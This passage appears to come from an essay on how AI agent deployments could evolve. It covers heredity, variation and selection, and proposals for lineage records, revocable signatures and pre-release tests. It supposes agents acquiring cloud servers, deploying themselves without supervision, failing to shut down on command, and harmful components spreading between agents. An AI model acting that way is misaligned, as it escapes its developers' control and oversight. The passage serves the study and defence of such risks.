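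The five properties show whether a deployment could evolve, but not who controls the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine has heredity, variation and selection pressure because people designed it to breed better agents. A deployment can have all five properties and produce only better skill files, since none of the properties concerns whether the variants that spread best do harm.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memory states, tools, adapters and merged models, and to give each agent variant a digital signature that the developer can revoke. Before release, developers would have to show that agents can't acquire cloud servers or deploy themselves without supervision, and that they still shut down on command in unfamiliar conditions. Lineage records would be especially useful for components, because a developer who found a harmful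 one could trace its copies, and a researcher could check whether the more harmful versions had left more descendants.

Most of these rules are simple prohibitions, so they don't measure how close a permitted deployment is to sustaining a harmful component. A developer could estimate that by planting harmless marked lines in a few agents' files, some with a request to be copied and some without, and counting how many other agents each line had reached a week later.
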